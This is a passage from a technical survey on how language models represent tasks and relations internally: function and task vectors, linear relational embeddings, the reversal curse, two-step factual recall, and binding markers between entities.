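For France, $M_{\text{capital}}\,s$ is the vector for Paris, and for Japan it is the vector for Tokyo. Adding $k_2$ instead of $k_1$ would give the vectors for French and Japanese. The vector $k_1$ contains no information about any country or city. It selects a matrix already stored in the weights. With $v$ fixed, the change in the output is an affine map of $s$, with matrix $M_{\text{capital}}$ and constant $k_1$. In this picture, a function vector selects an operator, and an LRE approximates that operator.

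Attention heads multiply in this way because the vector at the last position affects how much weight each head's fixed matrix gets, so adding $v$ can increase the weight of heads whose matrices help with capitals. MLP layers can also combine a task signal with information about the subject. Real function vectors aren't small, so the linear approximation may be poor, but the formula becomes exact if $J$ is averaged over the path from $h$ to $h + v$.

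A function vector could sometimes succeed without $J(s)$ changing. If later heads bring over Peru's main attributes regardless of the task, "Lima" may already score above every other capital. Boosting all capitals by a constant amount would then be enough, much as the anchor of an LRE seems to determine whether the output is Canberra or Sydney.

Todd and colleagues decoded each function vector into a distribution over tokens, then built a new vector that decoded to the same top 100 tokens. They tested both vectors on the query alone. For capitals, whose top tokens were names such as Moscow, Bangkok and Paris, the score fell from 83% with the original vector to 58% with the new one. For antonyms it fell from 48% to 5%, and for English to French from 45% to 5%. Promoting the right kind of word may therefore explain much of the effect for capitals, but very little for antonyms or translation.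 Antonymy is also symmetric, so a fixed offset couldn't turn each word's vector into that of its opposite.

Function vectors worked when Todd and colleagues added them in early and middle layers, but their effect dropped sharply in late ones. After the last layer, only the final normalization and the unembedding remain, so adding a vector there is nearly a pure translation. The drop suggests that the vector's effect depends on nonlinear computation in the layers that follow. Part of the drop could also occur because the residual stream's norm usually grows with depth, so the same vector makes a smaller relative difference.

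### How the examples produce the vector

Before 2023, the leading explanation of in-context learning was that it relied on a simpler kind of attention head. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) describe induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it. After "A B ... A", they promote "B". Olsson and colleagues argue that these heads also support in-context learning more generally. But literal copying can't produce "Lima" if the word isn't in the prompt.

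*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with the heads behind function vectors in models that include GPT-2 and seven sizes of Pythia, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The two kinds of head are distinct but correlated. According to *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (Xiong, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), the paper's main result is that learning from a few examples depends mainly on function-vector heads, and that the layers containing the important heads vary with the task. Todd and colleagues used a single set of heads for all tasks, which may therefore miss some of what matters for a given task.

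Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, took the vector apart by example. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and computed a function vector for each prompt separately instead of averaging over prompts. Then they ran the same prompt again, but let the last position attend only to the query and to example $i$. This gave a vector $v_i$ for each example. They fitted

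$$v \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

by least squares, with the same weights $w_i$ for all prompts in a batch. The sum had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the real vector and explained at least 87.5% of its variance. When they added the reconstructed vector to a run without examples, it recovered most of the real one's effect.

Some of this additivity comes from the architecture, because an attention head's output is a weighted sum over positions. It is less obvious that fixed weights would work across prompts, since attention depends on content. In ordinary prompts, the heads spread their attention quite evenly over the examples, with more on later ones.

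When some examples are ambiguous, the model gives more weight to those that identify the task. For instance, "B → B" could demonstrate copying or capitalization, while "b → B" shows that the task is capitalization. Wang and colleagues wrote prompts with two ambiguous examples for every clear one, and found that the heads attended more to the clear ones. This happened even when the examples could not attend to one another, and the effect was stronger when they could. On a scale where 1 means perfectly even attention, letting the examples interact lowered evenness by about 0.08 to 0.15 in ambiguous prompts and hardly changed it in ordinary ones.

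### Where in the prompt the vector forms

*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model builds up a representation of the task gradually and keeps it for the rest of the prompt. The tests used 14 simple tasks and Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Each example had a question line starting with "Q:" and an answer line starting with "A:".

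In one experiment, researchers inserted hidden states from different tokens at the matching tokens of a prompt without examples. They also trained a linear classifier on the states from each token to identify which of 14 tasks the prompt contained. The classifier worked reliably throughout the prompt. Inserting a state worked well only when it came from the colon just before an answer, and states from most other formatting tokens had little effect. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes that a task vector has formed only if inserting it makes the model nearly as accurate as the full examples do, and more accurate than the query alone does. By that standard, the vector exists at only a few tokens, although a classifier can identify the task from nearly all of them.

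This clearly illustrates the difference between what a probe can read from a vector and what the vector can make a model do. The information at the other tokens may still be useful, because the experiment moved only one token's state at a time, and later positions might use information from several tokens in combination.

The vectors at the colon became more effective with more examples, roughly tracking the model's own accuracy. The exceptions were counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three words. The models learned both tasks from examples, but the inserted vector recovered less than half of their accuracy even with 32 examples. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires keeping track of intermediate results, which one local vector may not be able to trigger. The same two tasks also transferred poorly in Qwen3 models. A vector's influence can also fade within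 a longer answer when the model has to do several independent subtasks in turn.

### A single combined example

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose a reason why one vector sometimes isn't enough. They conjecture that a task vector acts like a single example that blends the originals. If the examples are pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, the vector contains

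$$\tilde x = \sum_i \beta_i x_i, \qquad \tilde y = \sum_i \beta_i y_i,$$

with the same weights $\beta_i$ in both sums. They derive this form for simplified transformers whose attention has no softmax and which learn to solve random linear regression problems. In such a model, one example leads to the prediction

$$\hat y = \tilde y\,(\tilde x \cdot x) = (\tilde y\, \tilde x^\top)\, x$$

for a new input $x$. The matrix $\tilde y\,\tilde x^\top$ is a single read-write pair, so its rank is 1.

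A rank-1 matrix can swap two different vectors only if they are exact opposites. Suppose $Wx = y$ and $Wy = x$. Every output of $W$ is a multiple of the same vector, so $x = cy$ for some number $c$. Applying $W$ to both sides gives $y = cx = c^2 y$, so $c$ is 1 or −1, and the two vectors are identical or exactly opposite.

To test this prediction, Dong and colleagues mixed tasks with their inverses. In one such prompt, "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", the model has to change the case of each letter, whichever way round it comes. They compared ten examples with the task vector in Llama 7B:

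| Task | One direction, examples | One direction, vector | Both directions, examples | Both directions, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 100% | 91% | 100% | 55% |
| English to French | 83% | 84% | 54% | 35% |
| Present to gerund | 99% | 95% | 80% | 41% |
| Singular to plural | 88% | 78% | 76% | 51% |

The vectors for the reverse directions also worked, with accuracies of 65–99% across the study's tasks, so the difficulty comes from mixing the two directions. With mixed case, the model found the right letter but seemed to guess its case. A single vector still worked well for copying a letter (98%) and for antonyms (73%). Dong and colleagues had predicted both exceptions, copying because the two vectors are identical and antonyms because they treat the two vectors as opposites.

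The case-swapping result is the easiest to interpret because the model made no errors when given examples. For translation, the model's own accuracy fell from 83% to 54%, so the mixture was also harder to recognize.

The theory doesn't fully explain why task vectors succeed on tasks such as naming capitals. Every output of a rank-1 matrix is a multiple of the same vector, so France and Japan would get either the same capital or exactly opposite outputs. The simplified transformers have no stored facts and must get the whole mapping from their examples, while a language model can select a mapping it already has. The failures on mixed tasks also fit that view, since the vector would have to select one operator for "a" and another for "A".

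A task vector also matches or beats a typical single example. In the larger Llama 13B, a vector from ten examples scored 85% on word forms and 74% on translation, compared with 56% and 58% for one real example in the prompt. On factual tasks the two were about equal. Dong and colleagues inserted a different task vector at every arrow of a prompt with four examples. On mixed tasks this scored 73%, slightly better than the 70% for a vector at the last arrow only and the 67% for the examples alone.

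### What a fixed vector leaves out

Xiong and colleagues derive exactly what the examples do to a single attention head. Let $u$ be the head's output, let $w$ be the share of its attention that falls on tokens outside the examples, let $b$ be the part of the output that comes from the examples, and let $u'$ be what the head would output if it could not attend to the examples at all. Then

$$u = w\,u' + b.$$

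If a head puts 60% of its attention on the examples, $w$ is 0.4, so the examples add $b$ and shrink the query's contribution to 40% of its value without them. Adding a fixed vector can imitate $b$ but leaves $w$ at 1.

The researchers therefore record both quantities, average them over several queries, and apply them at every layer and position when the model runs without examples. They call the result a task operator. It scales each head's output by one number, so it is much simpler than a matrix that maps countries to capitals. In four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the task operator did better overall than task vectors and function vectors on eight tasks, from translation to mathematical reasoning. On simple tasks such as uppercasing, task vectors already recovered much of the benefit of examples, and the new method mainly matched or slightly improved on them.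 The identity is exact only for a single run, so using averages makes it approximate. Without the examples, the head also receives different inputs from earlier layers.

Function vectors and task vectors also work less well on tasks that depend on the structure of a sentence. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) tested GPT-J and Qwen3 4B on sentences such as "I do not call customer service often". One task was to find the negation ("not") and another was to find its scope, the words it applies to. Among sentences that the model got right with ten examples, the vectors recovered about 80–90% of the answers for the negation itself, but between 0% and 50% for its scope, depending on the output format.

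For scope, replacing the hidden state worked better than adding a vector to it, especially in late layers. Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that a replacement can overwrite what earlier layers have computed, whereas an added vector can't correct it. The scope answers often had several tokens, which may account for some of the difference between the two tasks.

### Relations in images

Most of these tasks use knowledge that the model acquired in training. A spatial relation in a picture, such as a lamp being above a chair, depends only on that picture, so it tests whether a vector can also trigger a relation between things in the current input. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (Fu, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) studies this in OpenFlamingo and Qwen3-VL, two models with about 4 billion parameters that take images as well as text.

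Each of their artificial images has one object in the centre, four others above, below, left and right of it, and a sixth elsewhere. Four example images demonstrate a relation. The prompt names the central object, and the model has to name the object that stands in that relation to it. The researchers found the important heads as Todd and colleagues did, except that they used examples that each showed a different relation instead of shuffling the answers. They built the function vector from the ten heads with the largest effects.

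The models were bad at this task to begin with. With four examples, OpenFlamingo got 10% right and Qwen3-VL got 27%, when picking one of the five other objects at random would give 20%. So Fu and colleagues also trained each function vector on 1,000 images without examples, while the model's weights stayed fixed. On images with ten objects that had not appeared in training, the results were:

| Model | Four examples | Function vector | Trained function vector |
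|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | 9.4% | 11% | 13.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | 21.3% | 23.3% | 72.2% |

The extracted vectors do barely better than examples, and neither does much better than guessing. The trained vector for Qwen3-VL is the same for every image, but the right answer depends on where the objects are. The model must therefore already have been able to find the object above another one, and the vector makes it do so. Because this vector was trained, its success doesn't establish that the model uses anything like it on its own.

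Fu and colleagues also combined vectors to get diagonal relations such as "above and to the left", for which they had no vector. Given one image with a correct pair $(x_1, y_1)$, they measured how probable each basic vector made the answer and used these probabilities as weights:

$$v = \sum_t w_t v_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{P(y_1 \mid x_1, v_t)}{\sum_{t'} P(y_1 \mid x_1, v_{t'})}$$

They then added $v$ while the model processed a new image. Qwen3-VL got 45% right, compared with 29% from four examples, and OpenFlamingo got 17%, compared with 8%. "Above left" is a blend of two relations between the same pair of objects, so a weighted average suits it well. Finding what is above the object to the left would require applying one relation to the result of another.

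## Whether the maps compose and invert

If relations are operators, their maps should combine like any other functions. The Eiffel Tower is in France, and the capital of France is Paris. Let $W_1 s + b_1$ be the map from landmarks to countries and $W_2 s + b_2$ the map from countries to capitals. Applying one after the other gives

$$W_2(W_1 s + b_1) + b_2 = (W_2 W_1)\,s + (W_2 b_1 + b_2),$$

which is another affine map, with the product $W_2W_1$ as its matrix. It should agree with a map estimated directly from prompts about the capital of the country where a landmark stands. Likewise, the map from capitals to countries should be the inverse, $W_2^{-1}(o - b_2)$. This second prediction holds only for one-to-one relations, since no map can recover France from "Europe".

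A feature list does not imply that the maps compose or invert. Translations also compose, but their order doesn't matter, because $s + b_1 + b_2 = s + b_2 + b_1$. Your father's mother and your mother's father would therefore have to be the same vector. Matrix products generally depend on order, so matrices can represent these two grandparents with different vectors.

### Outputs that are not valid inputs

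Researchers can't simply apply one LRE to the output of another, because an LRE's input and output come from different layers. In GPT-J, the map from countries to capitals takes the layer-3 vector at the word "France" as input. The map from landmarks to countries outputs a final-layer vector from which the unembedding predicts "France". Both vectors have 4,096 entries, so the multiplication is possible, but there is no reason to expect the vectors to be alike.

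A third map, $K$, would have to convert the final-layer vector into a layer-3 vector, making the combined matrix $W_2 K W_1$. Regression on pairs of such vectors could estimate $K$, but only countries left out of the regression would give a fair test. The final-layer vector may also lack the necessary information, because it only has to predict the next token. If that token is "United", the vector needn't determine which country is meant. Taking the object's vector from an earlier layer, as Chanin and colleagues do, might make the conversion easier.

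Inversion has the same problem, because the inverse of the capital map turns a final-layer vector for "Paris" into a layer-3 vector for France, while a map for the reverse question has to start from the vector at the word "Paris" and end in the final layer. The edits by Hernandez and colleagues use a pseudoinverse, but an edit only has to change the part of France's vector that affects the capital, so it can succeed without recovering the vector for France.

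### The reversal curse

Behaviour provides a less direct test, since a model that stored facts in an invertible form should answer questions in both directions. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". One set of 30 facts always put the name first, and another 30 put the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. The table shows how often the largest model then gave the right answer.

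| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

For facts trained with the name first, the model given the description assigned the right name no higher probability than a random name, so it had not even partly learned the reverse. Smaller GPT-3 models and Llama 7B failed too, although the training data included other facts in both orders. The failure concerns facts stored during training, since GPT-4 can easily reverse a statement that is in the prompt.

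A test with questions about real people gave a similar result. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. This test was less controlled, because the researchers didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data and the model may have been trained to withhold personal information. But Llama models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the celebrity.

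Later work found exceptions, mostly involving changes in training. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one reversal task for GLM, a model with a different training objective, compared with 0% for Llama. A modified fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, also trained models on text with the word order reversed but names kept intact, which greatly improved their performance on reversal tasks. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) suggests that models that fail an open question can sometimes pick the right answer from a list, according to a summary by Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*.

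A model could have an accurate map from countries to capitals and still be unable to answer the reverse question, so the reversal curse doesn't imply that the forward maps are wrong. In Paccanaro and Hinton's original method, Paris has the same vector whether it is a subject or an object. If training moves $W$ times France close to Paris and $W$ has a well-behaved inverse, the inverse takes Paris close to France. A transformer has one vector for Paris in the unembedding, for predicting it as an answer, and builds another at the word "Paris" when it reads the name. Training on "The capital of France is Paris" pushes the model to add Paris to the vector for France, but does little to make it add France to the vector it builds for Paris.

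### Relation matrices that run both ways

Kim and colleagues tested whether a different kind of training could produce reversible relations. They invented 1,000 families of ten people, with eight relations such as "husband" and "daughter" and 36 facts per family. For half of the families, they left the 12 facts about fathers and mothers out of the training data. A model could infer these from the other facts. For example, the husband of a boy's mother is his father.

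The experiment used 27 transformers trained from scratch, each with about 206 million parameters, and varied the weight decay, a penalty that discourages large weights. Every model learned its training data perfectly. All did poorly on the missing facts when weight decay was low, but with more of it some reached nearly 100% accuracy, while others still failed. Since family members share a surname and each family has three fathers and three mothers, guessing within the right family would give 33%.

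To find out how the successful models represented relations, the researchers fitted a matrix $M_r$ for each relation $r$ so that the score

$$s^\top M_r\, o$$

was close to 1 for true pairs of people and 0 for all others. They call this structure bilinear because the score is linear in $s$ and in $o$ separately. It is still an operator on the subject, since $s^\top M_r o$ is the inner product of $M_r^\top s$ with $o$. Unlike in an LRE, both vectors come from people's names at the same layer, so the output of one matrix can be the input of the next without a conversion.

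These matrices' accuracy at identifying the right person in new families peaked above 95% in the middle layers (6–9) of a successful model. They did poorly in a model that had failed on the missing facts. Translations and Jacobian LREs stayed near or below 33% in the successful model, and estimating the LREs from 500 examples instead of 10 didn't help. Some of the unsuccessful models had accurate LREs for a few relations, so in this experiment a good LRE was not a sign that a model could reverse its facts.

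Kim and colleagues then tested whether transposing a relation's matrix reverses the relation. Exchanging $s$ and $o$ in the score is equivalent to transposing the matrix, so the transpose of the matrix for "husband" should work for "wife". It did, and the transposes for "wife", "brother" and "sister" also worked for their reverse relations. But this result follows almost entirely from the fitting method. Every "husband" fact in the data has a matching "wife" fact, and the formula for $M_r$ gives the transposed matrix whenever subjects and objects trade places. If the two fits use the same regularization strength, the two matrices are transposes of each other in any model, so the transposed "husband" matrix works whenever the "wife" matrix does.

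The test of composition is more informative. The product of the matrices for "mother" and "husband" should identify fathers. This requires $M_{\text{mother}}^\top s$ to be close enough to the mother's actual vector for the second matrix to work on it. The fitting method doesn't guarantee this, because it only requires $M_{\text{mother}}^\top s$ to have the right inner products with everyone's vectors. It would if the vectors all had length 1 and were at right angles to each other. All four products tested were highly accurate in the successful model's middle layers, and all did poorly in the unsuccessful model.

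They also changed one person's husband by fine-tuning a single layer. Successful models usually updated the related facts, such as who the new husband's wife and children were, but unsuccessful ones almost never did. Across models, this ability correlated closely with the accuracy of the bilinear matrices ($R^2 = 0.94$), although much of that correlation may come from the gap between these two groups. The researchers never used the matrices themselves to change a model's answers. They acknowledge that it is an open question whether large models trained on ordinary text have similar structure.

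### Two facts in one pass

Completing "The spouse of the performer of 'Imagine' is" requires two facts. The first leads to John Lennon, called the bridge entity, and the second leads from him to Yoko Ono. A model can write down the first answer before looking up the second, but producing "Yoko Ono" immediately is harder.

Correct answers alone don't establish that the model took both steps, because it could have learned a direct association between "Imagine" and Yoko Ono. In 2024, Sohee Yang and others used interventions to look for both steps inside models, and in a second study they built a test to exclude such shortcuts. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) removed questions that a model could still answer when part of the prompt was missing, as in "The spouse of 'Imagine' is". They then inserted hidden vectors into another prompt that led the model to describe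 the entity each vector represented.

In six Llama and Pythia models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, this revealed the bridge entity at the end of "the performer of Imagine" for 46–75% of the questions that the models answered correctly. In the 40-layer Llama 2 13B, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 8 on average, while the final answer first appeared at the last position around layer 17. This fits two lookups in sequence, with the second in later layers.

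The researchers suspected that some second lookups fail because those layers lack the necessary fact. So they took a vector from a later layer, put it back at the same position in an earlier layer and let the model continue. This corrected 32–66% of the questions that a model had got wrong despite knowing both facts. A question counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked, so some successes may be luck. Still, the result suggests that a vector from a later layer can sometimes serve as input to an earlier one without conversion.

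On other two-step tasks, models show no sign of computing the intermediate answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, gave models ten examples of a two-step task without naming the relations. When Llama 3 3B gave the Spanish word for an English word's opposite, the logit lens showed the English opposite first. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, the director never appeared, even when the year was right. The intermediate answer tended to be absent when a single translation from the input embedding to the answer's unembedding vector fitted the whole task well ($r^2 = 0.65$ across tasks). The model may therefore treat some two-step relations as one relation.

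Khandelwal and Pavlick also measured how often models fail on a combination when they get all its parts right. On four tasks, the failure rate fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest, which has 405 billion parameters. It was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, which can write out its reasoning before answering.

Language models can fail two-step questions even when the prompt contains all the facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years and, for each of three other people, named which of the first three was born in the same year. No model reliably beat guessing when asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. These were research models answering without written reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about the best current systems.

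### Why good maps may not multiply

Two-step recall, such as finding the capital of the country a landmark is in, can be difficult even if each relation is perfectly linear. In the theoretical model of *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, the map for "country of" copies a short code for France out of a French landmark's vector. This code doesn't contain the capital, Paris, which is stored in France's much longer vector. Getting from the code to that vector requires another lookup.

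That lookup generally can't be linear. With 4,096 entities and 16 relations, each code has 72 entries. The outputs for 72 linearly independent codes determine a linear map completely, so it can't send 4,096 codes to 4,096 unrelated vectors. But in a real model, a matrix might work as a lookup table for countries, because there are only about 200 of them and the vectors are much longer.

The paper gives two ways for a model to answer a two-step question without writing down the middle step. It can use a large lookup table in its later layers, or it can store the answers to all two-step questions in the subject's vector, which requires space for $16^2 = 256$ answers instead of 16. Writing down the middle step avoids this extra storage, because once the model has written "France", it can look up the capital as it would for any other mention of France.

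Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a similar problem in an eight-layer transformer trained on artificial facts. The model learned every fact individually, but only some of the facts also appeared in two-step questions during training. It could answer new two-step questions if the second fact had appeared in such questions, even when the first had not. If the second fact had appeared only by itself, the model failed however long training continued.

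The first lookup worked for both single-fact and two-step questions. For a single fact, the lower layers had already found the answer, and a linear map from layer 5 to the final layer was almost exact. That map was much less accurate for two-step questions, because the upper layers still had to look up the second fact. When the researchers made the upper and lower halves of the network share weights and ran the network twice, the second lookup used the same weights as the first, and the network could answer all types of two-step question.

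### Multiplying the estimated maps

None of these experiments on two-step questions tests whether the product of two estimated maps is the right map for the combination. Khandelwal and Pavlick included a landmark-to-capital task, but they fitted one map to the whole task and didn't compare it with a product. Kim and colleagues tested products of trained matrices in small models of invented families. Nobody appears to have published the same test for Jacobian LREs in a model trained on ordinary text.

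Such a test would need a conversion $K$ that works for countries not used to estimate it. It would also need landmarks outside their country's capital, since the vector for the Eiffel Tower probably already encodes Paris. Replacing the second map with one for currencies should change the answers from capitals to currencies.

The errors of the two maps would also compound. GPT-J's maps are 36% faithful for landmarks' countries and 88% for countries' capitals, so even with a perfect conversion between them, their product would be about 32% faithful if the errors are independent. The same calculation for OLMo 3 7B, whose maps are 80% and 88% faithful, gives about 70%, so it is a better model to test. If a map estimated directly for the two-step question did well in OLMo 3 7B, but the product did much worse than 70% despite an accurate conversion, the model would probably be handling the question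 as a separate relation.

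## Whether operators supply what feature lists lack

Whether operators add anything to a feature list depends on what the model has to represent. This could be a stored fact about one entity, a relation the text states between two entities, the roles in "the dog bit the man", or a relation that did not appear in the model's training data.

### A stored fact about one entity

Feature lists handle stored facts better than the example of the dog and the man suggests. After enrichment, a list for the vector at "France" could include Paris, French and the euro, but it doesn't indicate which of these is the capital. An operator for "capital of" picks out Paris, and it can also pick out the capitals of countries that weren't used to estimate it.

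The evidence for linear operators is good for capitals and poor for CEOs. Even the operator for capitals may not be specific to capitals, since the matrix for largest cities worked about as well when combined with the anchor for capitals.

Wattenberg and Viégas discuss LREs as a way to relate two tokens in a text. On this reading, a relation holds between tokens $i$ and $j$ when

$$t_i \approx A t_j + b,$$

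where $t_i$ and $t_j$ are the tokens' vectors. This is a stronger claim than the one Hernandez and colleagues tested, because their maps end in a final-layer vector and not in the vector at the word "Paris". A model could have good maps of this kind and still not use them to relate two words that are both in the prompt.

### A matrix for each role

A plain sum of word vectors can't distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". Wattenberg and Viégas describe several ways to avoid this, and the simplest gives each role its own matrix. If $x$ is the one who bites and $y$ is the one who gets bitten, the sentence becomes

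$$r = Ax + By.$$

Suppose "dog" is $d = (1, 0)$, "man" is $m = (0, 1)$, and the two matrices are

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

$A$ copies a word into the first two entries of the sentence vector, and $B$ copies it into the last two. The two sentences are then

$$Ad + Bm = (1, 0, 0, 1), \qquad Am + Bd = (0, 1, 1, 0).$$

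Swapping the roles changes the sum, whereas $d + m$ is $(1, 1)$ in either case. Multiplying the sum by $A^\top$ identifies the biter by returning the first two entries, which are $(1, 0)$ if the dog bit the man and $(0, 1)$ if the man bit the dog. The passive "the man was bitten by the dog" gets the same vector as "the dog bit the man" because each matrix corresponds to a role. Paccanaro and Hinton's word-order matrices corresponded to positions, so they would give the active and the passive different vectors.

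The roles don't need separate entries. If $A$ and $B$ are random orthogonal matrices in a space with thousands of dimensions, then $Av$ and $Bv$ are nearly perpendicular for any feature direction $v$. The inner product of $r$ with $Av$ therefore roughly measures how strongly the biter has that feature. The measurement is noisier because twice as many directions now share the space, and adding more roles increases the noise further.

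Applying the matrices repeatedly can represent nested structure. If a phrase has two parts $c_1$ and $c_2$, its vector is $M_1c_1 + M_2c_2$, and this vector can be a part of a larger phrase. Since $M_1M_2$ and $M_2M_1$ generally differ, each place in the tree has its own product of matrices. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest looking for this scheme in real networks.

Attention heads do something similar, since each one multiplies vectors from other positions by a fixed matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. The match is inexact because a head's matrix has low rank, two heads need not write in different directions, and normalization and MLP layers also change the vectors.

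Both a role matrix and an LRE are operators, but a role matrix writes structure into a representation, while an LRE reads an attribute out of one. The role matrix can record the role of any noun, even an invented name, because it doesn't depend on facts about the noun. An LRE works only if the representation already contains the attribute, or the information later layers need to produce it. Either operator can exist without the other. For example, a model could have an excellent LRE for capitals and still represent each sentence as a plain sum, so the success of LREs is not evidence for role matrices. In the example, the closest counterpart to an LRE is $A^\top$, which reads out who did the biting.

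### Products, pointers and shared markers

Another option is to multiply the two vectors instead of adding them. The outer product $r = xy^\top$ is a matrix that contains every product of an entry of $x$ with an entry of $y$. It depends on the order of $x$ and $y$, and multiplying it by $y$ recovers $x$ up to a constant, because $ry = \|y\|^2 x$. But it has $n^2$ entries, so a network would have to compress it to fit into a vector of $n$ entries. There are also many more potential features. If $x$ and $y$ can each have any of 1,000 features, there are a million possible pairs, and many will be too rare for a sparse autoencoder to discover.

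In 1990, Paul Smolensky proposed the tensor product representation, which multiplies each word (the "filler") by a vector for its role instead of by the other word. In the fraction 3/7, for example, 3 is the filler of the numerator role (*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, 2026). Each filler can be recovered exactly if the role vectors are linearly independent.

Despite the different name, this leads back to role matrices. Suppose a network applies a matrix $W$ to the entries of $f\rho^\top$, where $f$ is the filler and $\rho$ is the role vector. If $W_k$ is the block of $W$ that acts on column $k$, then

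$$W\,\mathrm{vec}(f\rho^\top) = \Big(\sum_k \rho_k W_k\Big) f.$$

The expression in brackets is the matrix for that role. The role vector determines how much of each shared matrix goes into it, as a relation's vector did in the small network that Christ and colleagues trained.

Because a transformer keeps a vector for each token, it can also represent a relation across several vectors. One token's vector could contain a pointer to another token, as in $t_i + A_r p_j$, where $p_j$ encodes the other token's position and $A_r$ indicates the relation. Or both tokens' vectors could contain the same marker, as two database tables might share a customer number. Wattenberg and Viégas write this as $A_{\text{id}}t_i \approx A_{\text{id}}t_j$, where the matrix $A_{\text{id}}$ extracts the marker.

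They also describe a finding that, after BERT's word vectors are multiplied by one fixed matrix, the squared distance between two of them is close to the number of steps between the words in the sentence's grammatical tree. But distance is symmetric, so it can show that "dog" and "bit" belong together but not that the dog did the biting.

### Markers that bind two words

Shared markers have strong experimental support. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used prompts that place Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, followed by a question about where one of them lives. They proposed that the model adds a vector for "first pair" to both Alice and France, and a vector for "second pair" to both Bob and Thailand:

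$$\text{entity: } f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \text{attribute: } f_A(a) + b_A(k).$$

Here $k$ is the number of the pair. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country with the matching marker.

To test this in a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model, they estimated the difference between the two markers by averaging over 500 samples. Adding the difference to France and subtracting it from Thailand should swap the markers without changing the countries. The table gives the share of questions that the model answered according to the original text:

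| Change to the vectors | Estimated markers | Random vectors of the same length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99–100% | – |
| Swap the countries' markers | 0–3% | 98–100% |
| Swap the people's markers | 0–1% | 98–100% |
| Swap both | 97–99% | 97–100% |

Swapping one set of markers reversed the answers, and swapping both restored them, as the hypothesis predicts. The markers also worked across tasks. In prompts with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the markers with ones from a task about coloured shapes. Accuracy was 71%, compared with 88% for markers from the original task and 31% for random ones.

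A marker is an added vector, so it can appear in a feature list. The lists for "Bob" and "Thailand" would both include "second pair". Wattenberg and Viégas worry that such markers could be effectively random from one text to the next, which would make them invisible to a sparse autoencoder. But averaging over many texts would not have worked if these markers had been random.

The feature lists still leave out the step that compares the markers. Feng and Steinhardt suggest that attention heads might do this, since an attention weight depends on a product of two vectors. This comparison is an operator, but the same operator could be used for every relation. The markers record only that Bob is paired with Thailand, not that he lives there, so this account includes no matrix for "lives in".

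Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model bound the words differently, so markers aren't the only mechanism.

### Retrieval from longer lists

With only two or three pairs, a model can retrieve the answer by its place in the list. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested whether this still works with 20 groups of entities. A shorter version of their design uses two prompts:

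- Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

The researchers took the vector at the last token of the prompt about Ann, just before the model retrieved the answer, and inserted it into the prompt about Tim. The model should now answer "jam" if the vector contains "second pair", "ale" if it contains "Ann", and "pie" if it contains a pointer to the word "pie". They call these mechanisms positional, lexical and reflexive, respectively.

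The positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms all occurred in nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 2B, the positional mechanism dominated for the first and last groups but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle, where the other two contributed more. The reflexive mechanism was most important when the answer came first in its group. For a question such as "Who loves tea?", the representation at "Tim" can't contain information about tea, because the model processes "Tim" before "tea".

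Because a pointer to "pie" is hard to distinguish from the answer "pie" itself, the researchers repeated the test with "cod", a word that didn't appear in the other prompt. Inserting the vector from the same layer no longer produced the word, but inserting the vector from the next layer did. The vector therefore seems to contain a pointer at the first of these layers and the answer at the next.

To describe how the mechanisms combine, they gave each group $i$ the score

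$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,[i = i_R].$$

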